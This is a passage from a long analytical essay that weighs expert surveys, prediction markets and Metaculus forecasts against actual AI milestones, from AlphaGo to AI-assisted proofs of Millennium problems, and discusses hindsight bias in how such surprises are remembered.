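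Traders on Manifold had similar doubts. In October 2025 they gave "no proof" an 86% chance on *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, and a proof in which AI played a large part 11%. Only 20 people had traded, and the proof also had to appear in a prestigious journal. The price on *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* was 5% in December 2025 and 3% the following April. Those traders were right to be doubtful, since Anthropic found the first proof, but a market about one company can't show how likely they thought a proof by anyone was.

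In July 2026, Metaculus users still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz. By mid-November, their median forecast had moved to 2035. In between, AI solved Navier–Stokes, and on 6 October OpenAI released about 700 solutions to open problems at once. Williams counts 706, while Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722. One of the solutions concerned the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

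Forecasters' median date for a proof moved from 2044 in July 2025 to 2035 in November 2026. The implied chance of a proof only roughly doubled, from 3.6% to about 8% a year, despite an exceptionally eventful period in mathematics. Mowshowitz cautions that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035.

Other forecasts from those months can be put on the same scale:

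| Forecast | Stated | Chance within a month | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, mid-November 2026 | median 2035 | 0.7% | 7.2 bits |
| Terence Tao, about October 2026 | "2050" | 0.2% | 8.7 bits |
| A Claude model, asked about a 40-day period | 0.05% | 0.04% | 11.4 bits |

Tao was speculating about when an AI-assisted proof might come, so 2050 may not have been his median. The Claude model's figure would imply a median wait of about 150 years. When the model reviewed its answer, it identified its main mistake as overlooking the obvious clue that people tend to ask such a question when something has just happened.

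The institute's superforecasters did much better. Williams reports that they gave a 10% chance that someone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, which makes the Riemann proof a surprise of 3.3 bits. They apparently made this forecast after the Navier–Stokes result. If so, it covered less than four months and implies a chance of at least 29% a year. That figure is for all the remaining problems together, but it suggests that they took the autumn's results much more seriously than Metaculus users did.

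Part of the last month's surprise came from secrecy. By Alpöge's timeline, the work that led to the proof took about six weeks, beginning with one of the results that OpenAI released on 6 October and ending on 16 November, when he and Claude had proved a more general version of the hypothesis. The proof was announced four days later, so in those four days forecasters were estimating the date of something that had already happened, as Metaculus users had done after AlphaGo's secret match.

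### What people said afterwards

Few of those who reacted had left a dated forecast. The closest to one came from the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said of the Millennium problems in June 2025, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious." Fifteen months later, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described "an increasing sense of anticipation" in recent years, heightened by new technologies. Howlett's June article shows that the anticipation was real, and the institute had given awards for some of the human work behind it. But nothing in the announcement suggests that the president had recently thought AI was very far from contributing.

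Tao's earlier comments about what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would require may prove more accurate than the date he forecast. In March 2026 he said that a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge says the proof combines "two quite different ideas" and brings together an astonishing amount of number theory. Mathematicians have yet to work out how much of the proof is new.

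Eliezer Yudkowsky said that over three decades, people had named in advance a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Remarks by the mathematician Andrew Sutherland in 2024 give this some support. He said he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it, and that in such a world mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". His remarks show how hard he thought the problem was, but he didn't say when he expected a proof. Häggström remembered a 2019 blog post as another example, but when he reread it, he found that it was about P versus NP instead.

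Someone also suggested that the hypothesis must have been easier than people thought, the same explanation Yudkowsky once gave for Deep Blue's victory at chess. Nate Soares, who also writes about AI risk, accepted the suggestion but was not reassured, because finding much more efficient ways to build AI might also turn out to be easier than expected. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been writing a proof without AI, and a colleague announced it hours after Alpöge's. If Masullo's proof is correct, people were closer to a solution than forecasters knew, but he says the 900-page draft has problems.

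Within a week, traders on a real-money market raised their forecast of an answer to P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low and the new price was an overreaction. Traders also gave a 16% chance to a verified answer in the 37 days left in 2026. If the chance stayed at 16% for every 37 days, it would add up to about 85% by the end of 2027. That is higher than their forecast for the whole period, so they either overestimated the chance of an answer in the next few weeks or thought that someone might already have a proof.

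## Expert surveys with fixed lists of milestones

Go, protein structure prediction, olympiad mathematics and two Millennium problems are a poor sample for judging forecasters, because AI eventually succeeded at all of them. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks too cautious when judged only on successes.

Suppose a forecaster lists 30 tasks in 2020 and gives each a median wait of ten years, with the same chance of being achieved in each year that it remains undone. If the forecasts are right, about 13% of the tasks, or four, should have been achieved by 2022. All four would be about eight years or more ahead of their median date, and none of the other 26 could be late yet. A reporter who writes only about the four will conclude that the forecaster was far too pessimistic. The mistake will become obvious only around 2030, when about half of the tasks should be overdue.

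A fair test needs a list of tasks fixed in advance, including some that AI turned out not to manage. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues compiled the best-known list in 2016. Its 32 tasks range from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel.

### Whom Grace asked, and how

Grace's team wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and later repeated the survey with nearly identical questions:

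| Survey | Invited authors | Respondents | Response rate | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | two conferences | 352 | 21% | 32 |
| Summer 2022 | the same two | 738 | 17% | 32 |
| October 2023 | five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% | 39 |

Each respondent saw only a few of the tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that as few as 24 people answered for a given task in 2016, while each task got around 250 answers in 2023. They told respondents to call a task feasible once a top laboratory with plenty of money could get AI to do it within a year, if it chose to. A task can therefore count as feasible before anyone gets AI to do it, and even if nobody ever does.

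In 2023, half of the respondents gave the number of years until a task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two ways of asking produced different dates, though they should produce the same ones. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date was 17 years away among people asked for years and 34 among those asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues give the two groups equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the dates also depend on how one fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves.

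With response rates this low, the people who answered might have had unusual views. The team tried to prevent this with a vague invitation and, in 2023, a $50 reward, which had raised the response rate in a trial. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to take part, and they expected human-level AI sooner than others did. This would make the survey's dates slightly too late. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 she described the results as "coming soon", and they don't seem to be public yet.

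### The answers from 2016

In a June 2023 article in Asterisk, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander graded the first two surveys, with three judges helping to decide what AI had achieved. He judged that AI had done 11 of the 32 tasks. He found that the 2016 respondents' forecasts had been too early six times and too late six times, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling".

His own table is less even. Six tasks came earlier than forecast and two in the forecast year. Three came late, and another five had not happened although their date had passed, which makes eight late. The table below shows some of the tasks, along with the dates that the survey team itself published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*:

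| Task | 2016 forecast, Alexander's figure | 2016 forecast, published figure | 2022 forecast, Alexander's figure | Done by June 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain a program's moves in a game | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
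| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 | no |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2019 | 2024 | no |
| Fold laundry | 2021–22 | 2022 | 2027 | no |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice than they had | 2024–25 | 2034 | 2032 | no |

Alexander appears to have used only the answers of people who were asked for a year, while the published figures combine both groups. This matters a lot for his favourite example, the history essay. He was impressed that experts in 2016 had predicted exactly the right year, 2023, but the survey's abstract gives 2026. By the published dates, at least eight of the eleven achievements came a year or more early, and four tasks were overdue. The 2016 respondents therefore look somewhat too pessimistic, whereas Alexander thought they had got it "just right".

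Both counts have the same problem as the 30 imaginary tasks. In Alexander's table, respondents gave 15 tasks a date of 2026. AI had achieved six of them by June 2023, and these are the six he counts as early. The other nine could not yet be late, because 2026 had not arrived.

A fairer comparison includes all nine tasks in his table that were due before 2023. AI did only one of them, poker, by its date. It did three more late and had still not done the other five. If the medians had been accurate, we would expect AI to have done four or five of the nine on time. The published dates show the same pattern, but less strongly. Poker and a number-sorting task arrived about when expected, while Angry Birds, StarCraft, laundry and a test of learning Atari games quickly were overdue. The researchers were therefore too optimistic about several tasks they thought were close, even though they were too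 pessimistic about tasks they thought were ten years away.

### The answers from 2022

The second survey looks much worse. In Alexander's grading, nine tasks came earlier than the 2022 respondents forecast and none came later. Eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents had given them even a 10% chance, so each was a surprise of more than 3.3 bits. (Alexander calls the range between the 10% and 90% dates a 90% interval, but it covers only 80%.)

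The "none later" result is uninformative because he graded the 2022 forecasts in June 2023, and the earliest date in them was 2024. A better test compares the number of tasks AI achieved in that first year with the number the forecasts implied. AI had already achieved three of the nine tasks when the survey went out, so only six were new. If each task's chance of being achieved was constant over time, the 2022 medians imply three or four. Six is more than that, but ChatGPT accounted for five of them, and the forecasts would have looked good if OpenAI had released it a year later.

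In one respect, this makes the respondents' forecasts look more accurate than they were, because it assumes a constant chance over time. Respondents didn't think the chance was constant, and they gave most of these tasks less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

The forecasts for the three tasks that AI had already done are harder to excuse. Pluribus, a poker program, had beaten professionals in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this to take until 2027. Grace and colleagues kept every task on the list, even those they thought AI had done, so that the surveys would stay comparable. Alexander considered whether this had confused respondents, who might have assumed that a question about the future couldn't be about something in the past, but he pointed out that they did no better on the five tasks ChatGPT achieved three months after the survey. They expected those to take between four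 and ten years, about what they said for other hard tasks. Many respondents may also not have known that AI had already done the three tasks, since a specialist in computer vision, for example, has little reason to follow poker programs.

The forecasts were also nearly useless for predicting the order in which tasks would be achieved. The respondents expected Angry Birds first, and Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected a task and how soon it was achieved.

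#### Which gradings are doubtful

Several of the judges' decisions look generous compared with the full wording of the tasks in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*. Two of the tasks credited to ChatGPT require answering questions better than an expert "having found the answers on the internet", but ChatGPT couldn't search the web when it came out. Another requires a program to learn to sort much longer lists than it has seen, without being given the form of the solution, but ChatGPT had been trained on many explanations of sorting. A fourth requires explaining a machine's moves in any game that machines play well. The explanation only has to feel "concise and complete to a layman", so a fluent chatbot can pass with a wrong one.

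The poker milestone is doubtful for a different reason. Beating champions over thousands of hands shows skill, but winning the World Series of Poker also takes luck against a huge field. Alexander's two tables are also inconsistent, since the first lists transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video as done and the second doesn't.

A stricter judge would move some of these dates later by a year or two. This would barely improve the accuracy of the 2022 respondents, since they mostly expected the tasks around 2027 or later. It would do more to weaken Alexander's case for the 2016 respondents, because two of the doubtful tasks had a date of 2021.

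### Do respondents always give the same distance?

Alexander suggested that respondents may have been giving an answer that sounded reasonable rather than really forecasting dates. If a task sounds hard but possible, "about six years" seems reasonable in any year. This could explain why one survey looked so good and the next so bad. If the task was achieved in 2023, "about six years" would have been a good forecast in 2016 but a bad one in 2022.

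He tested this by comparing the dates in the two surveys, which were six years apart. The dates should have stayed the same if respondents kept to a particular year, and moved six years later if they kept predicting the same number of years ahead. The median slip was three years, halfway between the two.

This average combines two patterns. The typical answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks in 2016, and exactly five years for 16 of them in 2022. Respondents clearly liked round numbers, but they shortened the wait for many of the harder tasks, and eight of the predicted dates moved only one year later. The tasks whose predicted wait stayed about the same were mostly those that had seemed close in 2016. Respondents put nine tasks three to six years away in 2016, and the same nine two to five years away in 2022.

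Some of that slippage was reasonable. If no machine has folded laundry by the date a forecaster gave, the forecaster has to give a later one. If the chance of success is the same every year, the forecast should stay the same number of years away until there is new evidence. But by 2022 there was a great deal of new evidence, and some of the nine tasks had already been done.

Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, so the two surveys mostly compare different people. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey that went back to some of the 2016 respondents. Their date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change could be chance. Their dates for several of the nearer tasks had become earlier.

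The 2023 survey is the clearest evidence that researchers don't always predict milestones the same number of years away. It took place fourteen months after the previous survey, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. Grace and colleagues found that the predicted dates moved a year earlier on average, whereas a fixed distance would have moved them a little over a year later. Dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. The date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Researchers did respond to news, but mostly after the chatbots had become famous.

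### Tasks settled since June 2023

The largest miss on the 2023 list is a new item in which an AI is given a list of long-unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium problems, and solves one without further human input. Respondents put this 27 years away, around 2050. OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes less than three years later. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the forecast implies a 7% probability of a solution that early, or 3.8 bits of surprise. Since "feasible" means that a laboratory could do it within a year, the milestone arguably came in 2025, which would raise the surprise to 4.4 bits. The agents built on mathematicians' published methods, which the item's wording allows.

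AI systems that get perfect olympiad scores can presumably also match the best Putnam entrants, decades before the date forecast in the 2016 survey. The milestone of routinely producing publishable theorems is still open.

Easier tasks have come closer to their forecasts. One task in the 2016 survey was to translate about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but not trained as a translator. Alexander had not counted this as done in June 2023, but chatbots can now do it for the survey's languages, Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The forecast of 2023 or 2024, depending on the version, was therefore about right. In 2023, respondents gave at least even odds that AI could do each of two tasks without help by 2028: build a website that takes payments, and download and fine-tune a language model. Coding agents now do both, so these milestones came on time or early.

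It may never be clear whether AI has achieved other items on the list. One is a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40". This is hard to judge unless a song reaches the Top 40, and even then it may have done so because people were curious about AI.

### Forecasts that came too early

Angry Birds is a phone game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. Respondents in 2016 were 90% sure that AI would beat the best players at new levels by 2023. In June 2023, Alexander reported that it still hadn't. Few people have heard about this failure, although an outcome with a 10% chance carries 3.3 bits of surprise, about as much as AlphaGo's victory did under the "maybe ten years" forecast.

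The Angry Birds forecast may not be a true miss, though. The survey asked what a well-funded laboratory could do if it tried, and such a laboratory has little reason to spend a year on the game. The researchers may have overestimated how much interest it would attract.

That excuse doesn't apply to laundry, since a robot that folds clothes well would be worth a lot of money. The survey's milestone is a robot that folds "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Alexander's table lists it as "as well as the best humans", which is much harder. The 2016 forecast was 2021 or 2022, so the milestone was already overdue when he graded it. Companies have since shown robots folding clothes, but a demonstration doesn't establish that they can work as fast as a shop assistant.

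Outside the surveys, the best-known forecasts that predicted progress too early are about driverless cars and radiologists. In August 2016 Ford said it would have a fully driverless car, with no steering wheel or pedals, in a commercial ride service in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in a number of American cities, but most cars still need a driver.

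Ford's promise did not match what AI researchers expected. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that respondents to Grace's survey that same summer expected truck driving to be automated in about 2027. A company that is raising money or defending its share price has good reason to name an early date, and reporters tend to quote companies.

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten. Ten years later, AI matches or beats radiologists at reading some kinds of scan, so Hinton was partly right about what the technology could do. But his advice was bad, because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals still need radiologists and still train them.

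Like AlphaGo, these examples are not a fair sample. Sceptics remember them because they failed, just as enthusiasts remember the achievements that came early. But they do show that experts and companies can also be years too optimistic about AI, which a list of successes would not show.

### Metaculus's record on AI

Forecasting platforms have more settled questions than the surveys do, and their users also answer before anyone knows which questions will become famous. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a prize tournament on AI progress from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers, and an Open Philanthropy researcher checked the forecasts standing when each question closed. Most questions asked for a number, such as a benchmark score, the speed of the best chips, the count of new papers in a field or the value of technology companies.

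To look for bias, the researcher noted the percentile at which each result fell in the crowd's distribution. If forecasters have no bias, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles, and over all the questions they were. But benchmark results tended to fall at high percentiles, which means that forecasters had underestimated progress, while results on computing power and papers tended to fall at low ones.

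The errors balanced only because the tournament mixed these subjects, some of which have little to do with what AI can do. One set of questions was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another was about the number of papers posted in six months, which depends partly on conference deadlines. The benchmark questions are the most relevant to the achievements that people call surprising, and the crowd was too cautious on them, as the Hypermind forecasters were on MATH. When the crowd was too optimistic, it tended to be far off, with the result more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th.

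The forecasts were also not very accurate. About 70% of them beat an uninformed forecast that spread the probability evenly over the possible range. On the scale Open Philanthropy used, where that uninformed forecast scores 0, they averaged 0.7, compared with 2.2 for all Metaculus questions of this type. Accuracy didn't improve with more forecasters or a shorter wait for the answer. In an earlier and smaller contest, a group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had averaged 1.8 on 11 such questions, with no sign of bias, so either they were better forecasters or their questions were easier.

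The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. One analysis had described Metaculus's AI forecasts as "near chance". Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who both worked for Metaculus, replied that this relied on a small subset of the questions, or on treating a score of 0.207 as no better than a coin flip. A well-calibrated forecaster who was 71% sure of every answer would average about 0.207, so the crowd did better than chance, but not by a lot.

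Asterisk cites another comparison, in which the forecaster Vasco Grilo compared Metaculus with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points over all 1,373 yes-or-no questions and by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. Its advantage on AI was therefore about 70% as large as its overall advantage, though Alexander describes it as about half. The AI questions may have been harder, or Metaculus users may have known less about AI than about politics.

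More recent benchmark forecasts did well in one case and missed in another. In the case that missed, members of the expert panel LEAP gave median forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030 for the best score on a set of very hard programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though the problems change each quarter and later sets may be harder.

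In the Metaculus tournament, forecasters had been too low on benchmarks and, if anything, slightly too high on economic measures. A separate group of forecasters, however, had been about right on benchmarks for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that this group underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Adjusting the group's 2025 forecasts to correct for the tournament's errors would therefore have made them worse on both benchmarks and revenue.

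## Why later accounts of surprise differ from the record

For most of these landmarks, the table lists the forecast that is most useful because it has a date and either a stated probability or wording that can be converted into one. A surprise counts as "documented" if forecasters gave the event less than a 10% chance roughly a year or more beforehand.

| Event | Best forecast on record | Lead time | Probability | Surprisal | Verdict |
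|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, announced January 2016 | Metaculus users | about a month | 20–30% | 1.7–2.3 bits | partly documented |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Good Judgment Open users | one day to five weeks | 65% | 0.6 bits | exaggerated |
| Programs score 90% on Winograd schemas, November 2019 | no dated probability | – | – | – | record too thin |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | AlQuraishi | two years | 13–29% | 1.8–2.9 bits | partly documented |
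| 50% on MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind forecasters | ten and a half months | under 5% | over 4.3 bits | documented |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | tournament experts; superforecasters | about three years | 8.6%; 2.3% | 3.5; 5.4 bits | documented |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | LEAP experts | one year | 4–7% | 3.9–4.6 bits | documented |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Metaculus users | sixteen months | 5–8% | 3.7–4.3 bits | documented |

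The probabilities for AlphaFold 2 and the two Millennium problems are based on a constant chance over time, so they could be off by about one bit in either direction.

People cite AlphaGo's defeat of Lee more often than any other example, yet it has the lowest surprisal in the table, partly because the forecast was made in the last few weeks before the match. Rémi Coulom's remark from two years earlier is a fairer comparison. It gives 2.9 bits, which is still lower than any of the four documented surprises. One of those four is the score on MATH, a test few people outside the field have heard of.

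### How the claims drift

On the day the Fan Hui result came out, Smithsonian Magazine reprinted Piet Hut's 1997 guess that Go might take a hundred years, and said the moment had arrived "a hundred years or so ahead of schedule". Even by Hut's guess, it was only about 81 years early. The bigger mistake was to treat a guess from 1997 as the schedule in 2016, after Feng-hsiung Hsu, Coulom and Nick Bostrom had each forecast a date no more than about a decade away.

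Secrecy can also make progress look more sudden than it was. According to Wikipedia, DeepMind held back the Fan Hui result to coincide with its paper in Nature. The Metaculus forecast rose in January 2016 because the public learned of the result then, but the rise could be mistaken for a sudden advance in computer Go that month.

Many accounts also merge the two Go matches, attaching the greater surprise of the first, against Fan, to the more famous second, against Lee. Just before the match with Lee, CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* reported that nobody had expected the progress shown by the win over Fan for another ten years or so. Google DeepMind now gives the same ten-year figure for the defeat of a world champion. But experts changed their minds between the two matches. The Future of Life Institute article from January quotes Francesca Rossi of IBM, who said that researchers "did not expect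 this to happen so soon". In the same article, Stuart Russell of Berkeley would not predict with confidence that humans would stay ahead much longer, and Bart Selman, another AI researcher, thought superhuman play was probably within reach. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that experts thought Lee "may still beat" the program, which suggests they no longer thought the machine needed ten more years.

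With the Winograd schemas, later accounts drifted toward understating the surprise instead. Someone who accepts the designers' later view that the test did not measure common sense may leave the result off a list of AI's surprises. But the designers' prediction that text would not help much in solving the schemas was wrong, whatever the test measures.

Companies also benefit from a dramatic story. DeepMind's announcement of AlphaFold 2 included Venki Ramakrishnan's remark that it had come "decades" before many in the field would have predicted. He may well have been right about the people he knew, but DeepMind chose which reactions to print, and Mohammed AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast of perhaps four years would have been less dramatic. Paul Christiano made the same complaint about AlphaGo in a 2021 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He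 said it shouldn't matter much that "DeepMind marketing can find an expert who makes a really bad forecast".

Magazines have the same incentive. Engelking wrote in Discover (*Go, Go AlphaGo*) that AI experts had said a win like AlphaGo's wouldn't happen in 2016, and that "even 2030 would be a stretch". David Levy's forecast of 2035 fits this, but the other specialists who gave dates in the two years before the match gave earlier ones.

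### The dispute over AlphaGo

In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee. He said he hadn't disagreed at the time, had bet accordingly, and had changed his views afterwards. He used this as an example of good forecasters failing to anticipate a sudden advance in AI.

A reader looked up the old forecasts and found probabilities of about 65% on both Good Judgment Open and Metaculus. The reader called Yudkowsky's statement false and thought the error mattered because much of Yudkowsky's argument seemed to depend on AlphaGo having been a surprise. If the forecasters were right and Yudkowsky was wrong, that is a small reason to trust forecasters more.

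Yudkowsky replied that both platforms were open to anyone, whereas he had meant superforecasters specifically. He said he had bet his own money and advised others to do the same, and would be surprised if his memory were that bad. As an example, he linked to a comment on Good Judgment Open that he thought he might have read at the time.

The linked discussion on Good Judgment Open partly supports him. A superforecaster there gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning, then lowered it to 5%, and gave Lee a 65–75% chance of winning all five games. Of his roughly 50 forecasts, he ranked this one among the five he was most confident about. He thought Fan would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet Fan had won two of his informal games against AlphaGo. Chess programs had needed nine years to get from beating an International Master to beating Garry Kasparov, and AlphaGo had five months to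 improve.

In another thread on Good Judgment Open, a second superforecaster gave AlphaGo an 8% chance, but admitted that part of the 8% was "playing the game", meaning the platform's scoring, and that everyone else's forecasts were moving the other way. The first superforecaster had also told a questioner not to copy him because his recent scores had been awful.

Other readers thought it didn't matter which match it was. Metaculus users had raised their probability from about 20% to 90% after the news about Fan, which these readers took as evidence that forecasters had failed to foresee a jump in Go, even if Yudkowsky had misremembered when it happened. One reader answered that the question covered only 2016, so someone could have expected a breakthrough soon and still given it a low probability of arriving that year.

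The platforms' users as a whole did not give AlphaGo a 20% chance, and at least two superforecasters gave it much less. Yudkowsky's memory probably had a real source. But we can't infer the average among superforecasters from two people who chose to argue their case in the comments, so we can't confirm or refute his 20% figure.

The jump in January was real but amounts to only about two bits of surprise, and later descriptions make it sound larger. Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2021 that "everyone thought it would be a few more years", but gave the 30% forecast in the same paragraph. That forecast was for 2016 alone.

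Go players were more doubtful than forecasters. Hyung Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia wrote during the match that top professionals had been confident of an overwhelming human victory. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, a poll on a Go forum, Uberdude (2016) asked members to predict the score. Of the 113 votes now on the page, 80 are for Lee, 23 (20%) for AlphaGo, and 10 for "too close to call". A member who thought AlphaGo had a 40% chance would still have voted for Lee, so the result doesn't mean members gave AlphaGo a 20% chance.

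The poll's results also seem to have changed after the match. On the day it ended, Uberdude congratulated the seven people who had correctly predicted 4–1 to AlphaGo. The page now shows twelve votes for that score. Unless he miscounted, five of those votes were added after the result was known.

Judged by the forecasts, Lee Sedol winning a game was more surprising than AlphaGo winning the match. After Lee had lost the first two games, 73 people answered Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* Their combined forecast ended at 25%. Lee won the fourth game, which amounts to 2 bits of surprise, compared with 0.6 bits for AlphaGo winning the match.

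#### How far ahead of the trend was Go?

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how far AlphaGo had departed from the earlier trend. Christiano thought the match with Lee was only slightly ahead of it. But a successor that DeepMind described in 2017 was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the best program of 2012. Go programs had been gaining around 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for faster hardware and some more for flaws in the ratings, and settled on about ten years.

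When Christiano first estimated five or six years, using handicap stones, Yudkowsky worried that people could search for a measure that made the past look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph he relied on dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But his final estimate is a concession to Yudkowsky, because it makes the whole episode a large break in the trend. "A decade early" reasonably describes DeepMind's 2017 program but is a poor description of the one that beat Lee.

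### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias, the best-known error in how people remember past surprises, makes those surprises look smaller, so it doesn't explain the exaggerated claims.

The classic experiments are in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each event had four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had occurred, which was false for three of those groups. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

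Students who weren't told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. Knowing the outcome thus reduced its surprisal from 1.6 bits to 0.8. False outcomes had the same effect, as students who had read that the Gurkhas won put the probability of that result at 38.4% instead of 21.3%. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

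He then asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than students who didn't know it. In a third experiment, students guessed what uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. So people misjudge what others could have known by almost as much as they misjudge their own past knowledge. Anyone who claims today that AlphaGo or the Olympiad gold was easy to foresee may be making the same mistake.

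People also misremember forecasts they actually made. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events on the trips were. Up to six months later, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. They remembered almost no cases in which an event they had called unlikely happened, though there had been many.

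Attempts to replicate the 1975 results have had mixed success. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one success from 2021 and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The successful study had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. But the case for hindsight bias doesn't depend on the few stories used in these studies. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 papers on it, in settings that include elections, medical diagnosis and sport.

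The typical effect is also modest. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds people assigned to it. If forecasters gave a landmark a 10% chance and later remembered giving it twice the odds, they would recall a probability of about 18%, which reduces the surprise from 3.3 bits to 2.5.

#### When the outcome is a shock

Very surprising outcomes may produce the opposite error. In *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?*, Ofir and Mazursky (1997) report three experiments. They found the usual bias when people were mildly or moderately surprised, but the bias reversed when people were highly surprised. They attribute the reversal to people using their surprise as a clue to what they would have predicted. Someone who is astonished concludes, "I would never have guessed that", and underestimates the probability they would have given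 beforehand.

Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, Defense, or Making Sense*, proposed that surprise leads people to look for an explanation, and that its effect on hindsight bias depends on whether they find one. If they do, the outcome starts to look obvious and the bias grows, but if they don't, the bias may shrink or reverse. Four experiments supported this.

Ash (2006), in *Can Exposure to Post-outcome Information "Debias" the Hindsight Bias?*, tested the rival theories with 133 students. They read about an invented tennis match or battle, rated each side's chances and then learned who had won. Some also read arguments for why that side should have won, and others read arguments for why it should have lost. A week later they tried to recall their original ratings. The students who had read arguments against the winner were the most surprised and showed the most hindsight bias. This fits Pezzo's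 theory better than Ofir and Mazursky's, although the result of an invented match or battle is unlikely to surprise anyone as much as AlphaFold 2 surprised AlQuraishi.

If Yudkowsky misremembered 65% as 20%, ordinary hindsight bias can't explain the error, because it would have raised the figure. The reversed bias that Ofir and Mazursky found could explain it, since he described AlphaGo as an event that changed his mind. AlQuraishi recalled expecting to wait until the late 2020s, but he hadn't written this down, and his memory may be distorted in a similar way. By contrast, the machine-learning researcher Irpan had an explanation for AlphaGo within a day and called it "not surprising", as Pezzo's theory would predict.

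Selective quotation and careless copying are enough to explain the most widely repeated claim, that experts had thought success at Go was ten years away. The explanations above don't apply to it, because David Silver and Demis Hassabis published the claim before the match with Lee and were describing other people's forecasts rather than remembering their own.

Underestimating and exaggerating past surprises cause different problems. Fischhoff warned that people who underestimate past surprises have little reason to change the beliefs that led to them. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) adds in its abstract that seeing no surprises in the past could lead to many in the future. Exaggerating past surprises may lead people to stop listening to forecasters who were roughly right.

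### Did the builders know better?

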